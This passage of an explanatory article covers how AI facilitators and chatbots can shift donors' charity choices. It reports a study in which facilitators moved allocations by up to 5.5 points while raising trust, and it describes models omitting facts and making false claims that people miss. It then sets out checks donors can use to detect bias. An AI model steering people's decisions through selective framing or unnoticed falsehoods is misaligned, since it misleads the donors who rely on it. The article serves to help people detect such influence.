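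The first study compared facilitators based on Gemini, Claude and GPT models. The second used only Gemini and compared a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one that looked for problems such as agreeing too early, and no facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. They mainly said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal than before.

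In an exploratory analysis, Parisi and colleagues found that the facilitators nevertheless shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, or $55 of a $1,000 gift. This was the largest of several shifts, so it likely overstates the typical one. The models may not have preferred those charities, since a summary might help whichever charity is easiest to argue for. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions where the facilitators shifted the results. An adviser that only asks questions and restates the donor's values could also steer the donor, by restating some values and not others.

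### Checks a donor can make

Donors can test advice by asking again in a new conversation with memory switched off, so that earlier answers don't affect the new one.

The easiest check is to reverse the order of the charities and ask again. One reversal isn't enough, because answers can vary even when the order has no effect. If a model picks nets over the food bank 70% of the time in either order, two conversations will still disagree 42% of the time. Asking three times in each order is more informative. If all three answers name one charity in the first order and the other charity in the second, a model unaffected by order would produce that pattern at most about 3% of the time. A model that passes may still favour one charity in both orders.

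Donors can also change the values they state, for example from "people in my own town come first" to "it doesn't matter where people live". If the model recommends nets both times, the donor can ask how strong a local preference would have to be to change the recommendation. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the donor's occupation, also helps. If that changes the recommendation too, the model may be reacting to any new detail, so its response to the stated values is weaker evidence that it follows them.

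A third check is to ask for the best case for the option the model rejected. This can reveal facts that the first answer omitted. For example, chatbots that had barely mentioned farmed animals gave credible figures once testers asked about them. But models can write persuasively for almost any charity, and the people who debated politics with a model were poor at noticing its false claims. The donor should look up the figures and ask for an equally long case for the recommended charity, because a strong argument tends to seem decisive when read alone.

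These checks can reveal only large effects. In 20 conversations, a three-percentage-point lean towards nets would add an average of 0.6 recommendations, far too few to notice. The checks also can't show whether the model's facts are right, or whether hidden instructions from the operator shaped the answer. Trying another company's model might expose such instructions, but if both models learned the same leaning from similar text, the donor will take their agreement as confirmation.

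These checks also cannot reveal a charity that the model never mentions. A donor who starts with three charities can reorder them and argue for each without learning that a fourth would suit the donor better. To find it, the donor could ask the model for options outside the list, or consult several evaluators that work on different causes.
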